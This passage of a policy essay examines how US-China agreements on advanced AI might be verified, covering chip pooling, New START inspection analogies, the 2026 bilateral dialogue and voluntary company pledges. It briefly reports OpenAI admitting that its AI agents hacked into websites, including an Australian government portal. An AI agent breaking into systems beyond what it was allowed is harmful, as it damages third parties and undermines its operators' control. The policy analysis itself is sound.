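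Their alternative is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Members could put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special hardware or keep them on separate networks. They could also refuse to sell military AI to countries that didn't follow the same rules. Vaynman and Volpe cite long-range missiles and space rockets as a precedent. The superpowers deployed the two in similar ways in the 1960s, but by the 1970s the missiles were in remote underground silos and the rockets were still above ground, so observers could easily tell them apart.

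A cartel might make AI-enabled weapons easier to monitor, but it would do little about the projects that MAIM is meant to deter, because a company's research model could count as civilian until its government used it for war. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that the major powers will reach each milestone at about the same time and that breakthroughs will be fairly public, so their plan isn't designed for a large, secret lead.

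### What worked for warheads

The United States and Russia have inspected each other's nuclear missiles without revealing their warhead designs. The New START treaty of 2010 limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts opened it with the warheads covered. The inspectors could then count the covered objects. If the hosts said an object wasn't nuclear, the inspectors could check with a radiation detector.

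An AI inspector that answered only yes or no would protect secrets much as covers on warheads did during New START inspections. But New START limited the number of warheads, which inspectors could count with the covers on. Counting AI chips isn't enough, because the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work on the same day.

Small violations also mattered less in nuclear arms control. Twenty hidden warheads would have added about 1 per cent to either arsenal and would not have let its owner escape retaliation. One hidden AI project could matter much more if an AI lead could be decisive. Inspectors can also lose access. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in March 2020 and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

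### Putting the chips under one organisation

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a proposal that extends MAIM, would make verification easier by having an international organisation hold most of the world's advanced AI chips at a few secure sites and coordinate AI development there. At first, the organisation would use a streamlined decision-making process modelled on that of the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and four other countries pooled control of those industries in the 1950s.

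Both the organisation and its member states could stop a dangerous project. The organisation could cut off access to its chips and models. Members could use collective off-switches and, in an extreme case, intervene alone. The members would keep this power partly to prevent the organisation from becoming tyrannical.

The proposal identifies a real gap in MAIM. Even if two states had equally capable AI, each could gain by using it to automate industry and the armed forces more aggressively than its rival. Shared control of the chips could slow this race as well as the race to build better models.

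Under this plan, France, Britain and the European Union could start by forming a coalition open to anyone and announcing which AI projects they would act against. But a European threat to intervene in an American or Chinese project would be even less credible than the threats the two great powers might make against each other. The state with the most chips would also give up the most by joining. A few shared sites would be easy to inspect, but they would also be a prize for anyone who could seize them.

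The proposal also depends on finding nearly all the chips. By its estimate, better software may make the same hardware about ten times as effective every year. If so, a state that hid 1 per cent of today's chips could do as much with them in two years as all of today's chips can do now.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and in September 2026 they began a new dialogue alongside trade talks. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. A few days later, before a summit in Washington with President Xi Jinping, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). *The U.S. and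 China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) pointed out the contrast between the talks and Trump's public statements.

The summit produced two agreements, which the two governments described differently. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about "risks and benefits related to SI", and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" about "risks and benefits related to AI", and a channel "for AI incidents". The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, while the State Council said it would take place in November.

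Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the American title doesn't mean the talks are mainly about systems vastly better than humans. The published wording commits the two governments to talk and to set up a channel, but it doesn't limit any model, chip or data centre, or provide for inspections.

A channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked what would happen if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion isn't a deliberate attack. A call might allow time for an investigation, although a real saboteur would make the same denial. It also isn't clear what counts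 as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify, and who would answer the call on each side.

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command. He also hoped it would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Shared testing methods would be a modest start on verification, because governments need an agreed way to measure capability before they can agree to limit it.

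Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted.

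Bessent later said on television that the two leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. An unwritten understanding is easy to deny or reinterpret, and this one would not slow AI research even if both sides honoured it.

The summit was separate from the formal dialogue. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two governments had set the next round for 27 November, following the September round chaired by Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. It is unclear whether the November round went ahead or produced anything.

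### How far would they go?

Trump's public position leaves little room for an enforceable limit. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control and stifle" AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The next day he said the two countries could work together on safeguards, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported. These are statements of policy, not law, and they don't stop a company from slowing down by itself or bind the next president.

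The American, Chinese and Russian leaders were much clearer about nuclear weapons, repeating in a joint declaration in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They made no similar declaration about a race to superintelligence, and Trump's remark suggests he thinks someone can win it.

China's official language is more favourable to regulation. Daily Sabah reports that Xi called in the summer for laws, technological monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI under control. This does not show whether Beijing would let foreign inspectors into its data centres, because a government can support regulation in general while refusing the intrusive parts.

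The dispute over chips makes agreement harder. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the restrictions to test the fragile détente. Such restrictions may also weaken verification in the long run. Trump acknowledged that China would develop its own chips if the United States refused to supply them. If China succeeds, inspectors will no longer be able to track nearly all new chips by watching a few companies outside China. They will also need access to Chinese factories.

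Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He suggested that Trump felt free to approve the talks because he was confident the United States was ahead. If so, a Chinese breakthrough could end American interest in the talks just when the danger of an attack was greatest.

### The companies' promises

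Some American companies have asked for more restraint than their government has. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026): independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Neither promise sets a maximum speed for development. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, so even the American companies don't agree on the second step.

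On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It doesn't require any company to slow down, and it places no obligation on China.

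These promises might still help with verification. Baker and colleagues suggest using voluntary company commitments to run pilot programmes, and evaluators inside an AI company could find out which records are useful and which are easy to fake. Their reports wouldn't reassure Beijing unless Chinese experts could check them, but governments might later use the tools the evaluators tested to verify an agreement.

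Governments can change their minds quickly after a crisis. Baker and colleagues cite the cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they think an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss might have a similar effect. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon after such a shock. The chip features, sensors and trusted computers still need years of work, so they would be ready in time only if someone had begun developing them before either government wanted a treaty.
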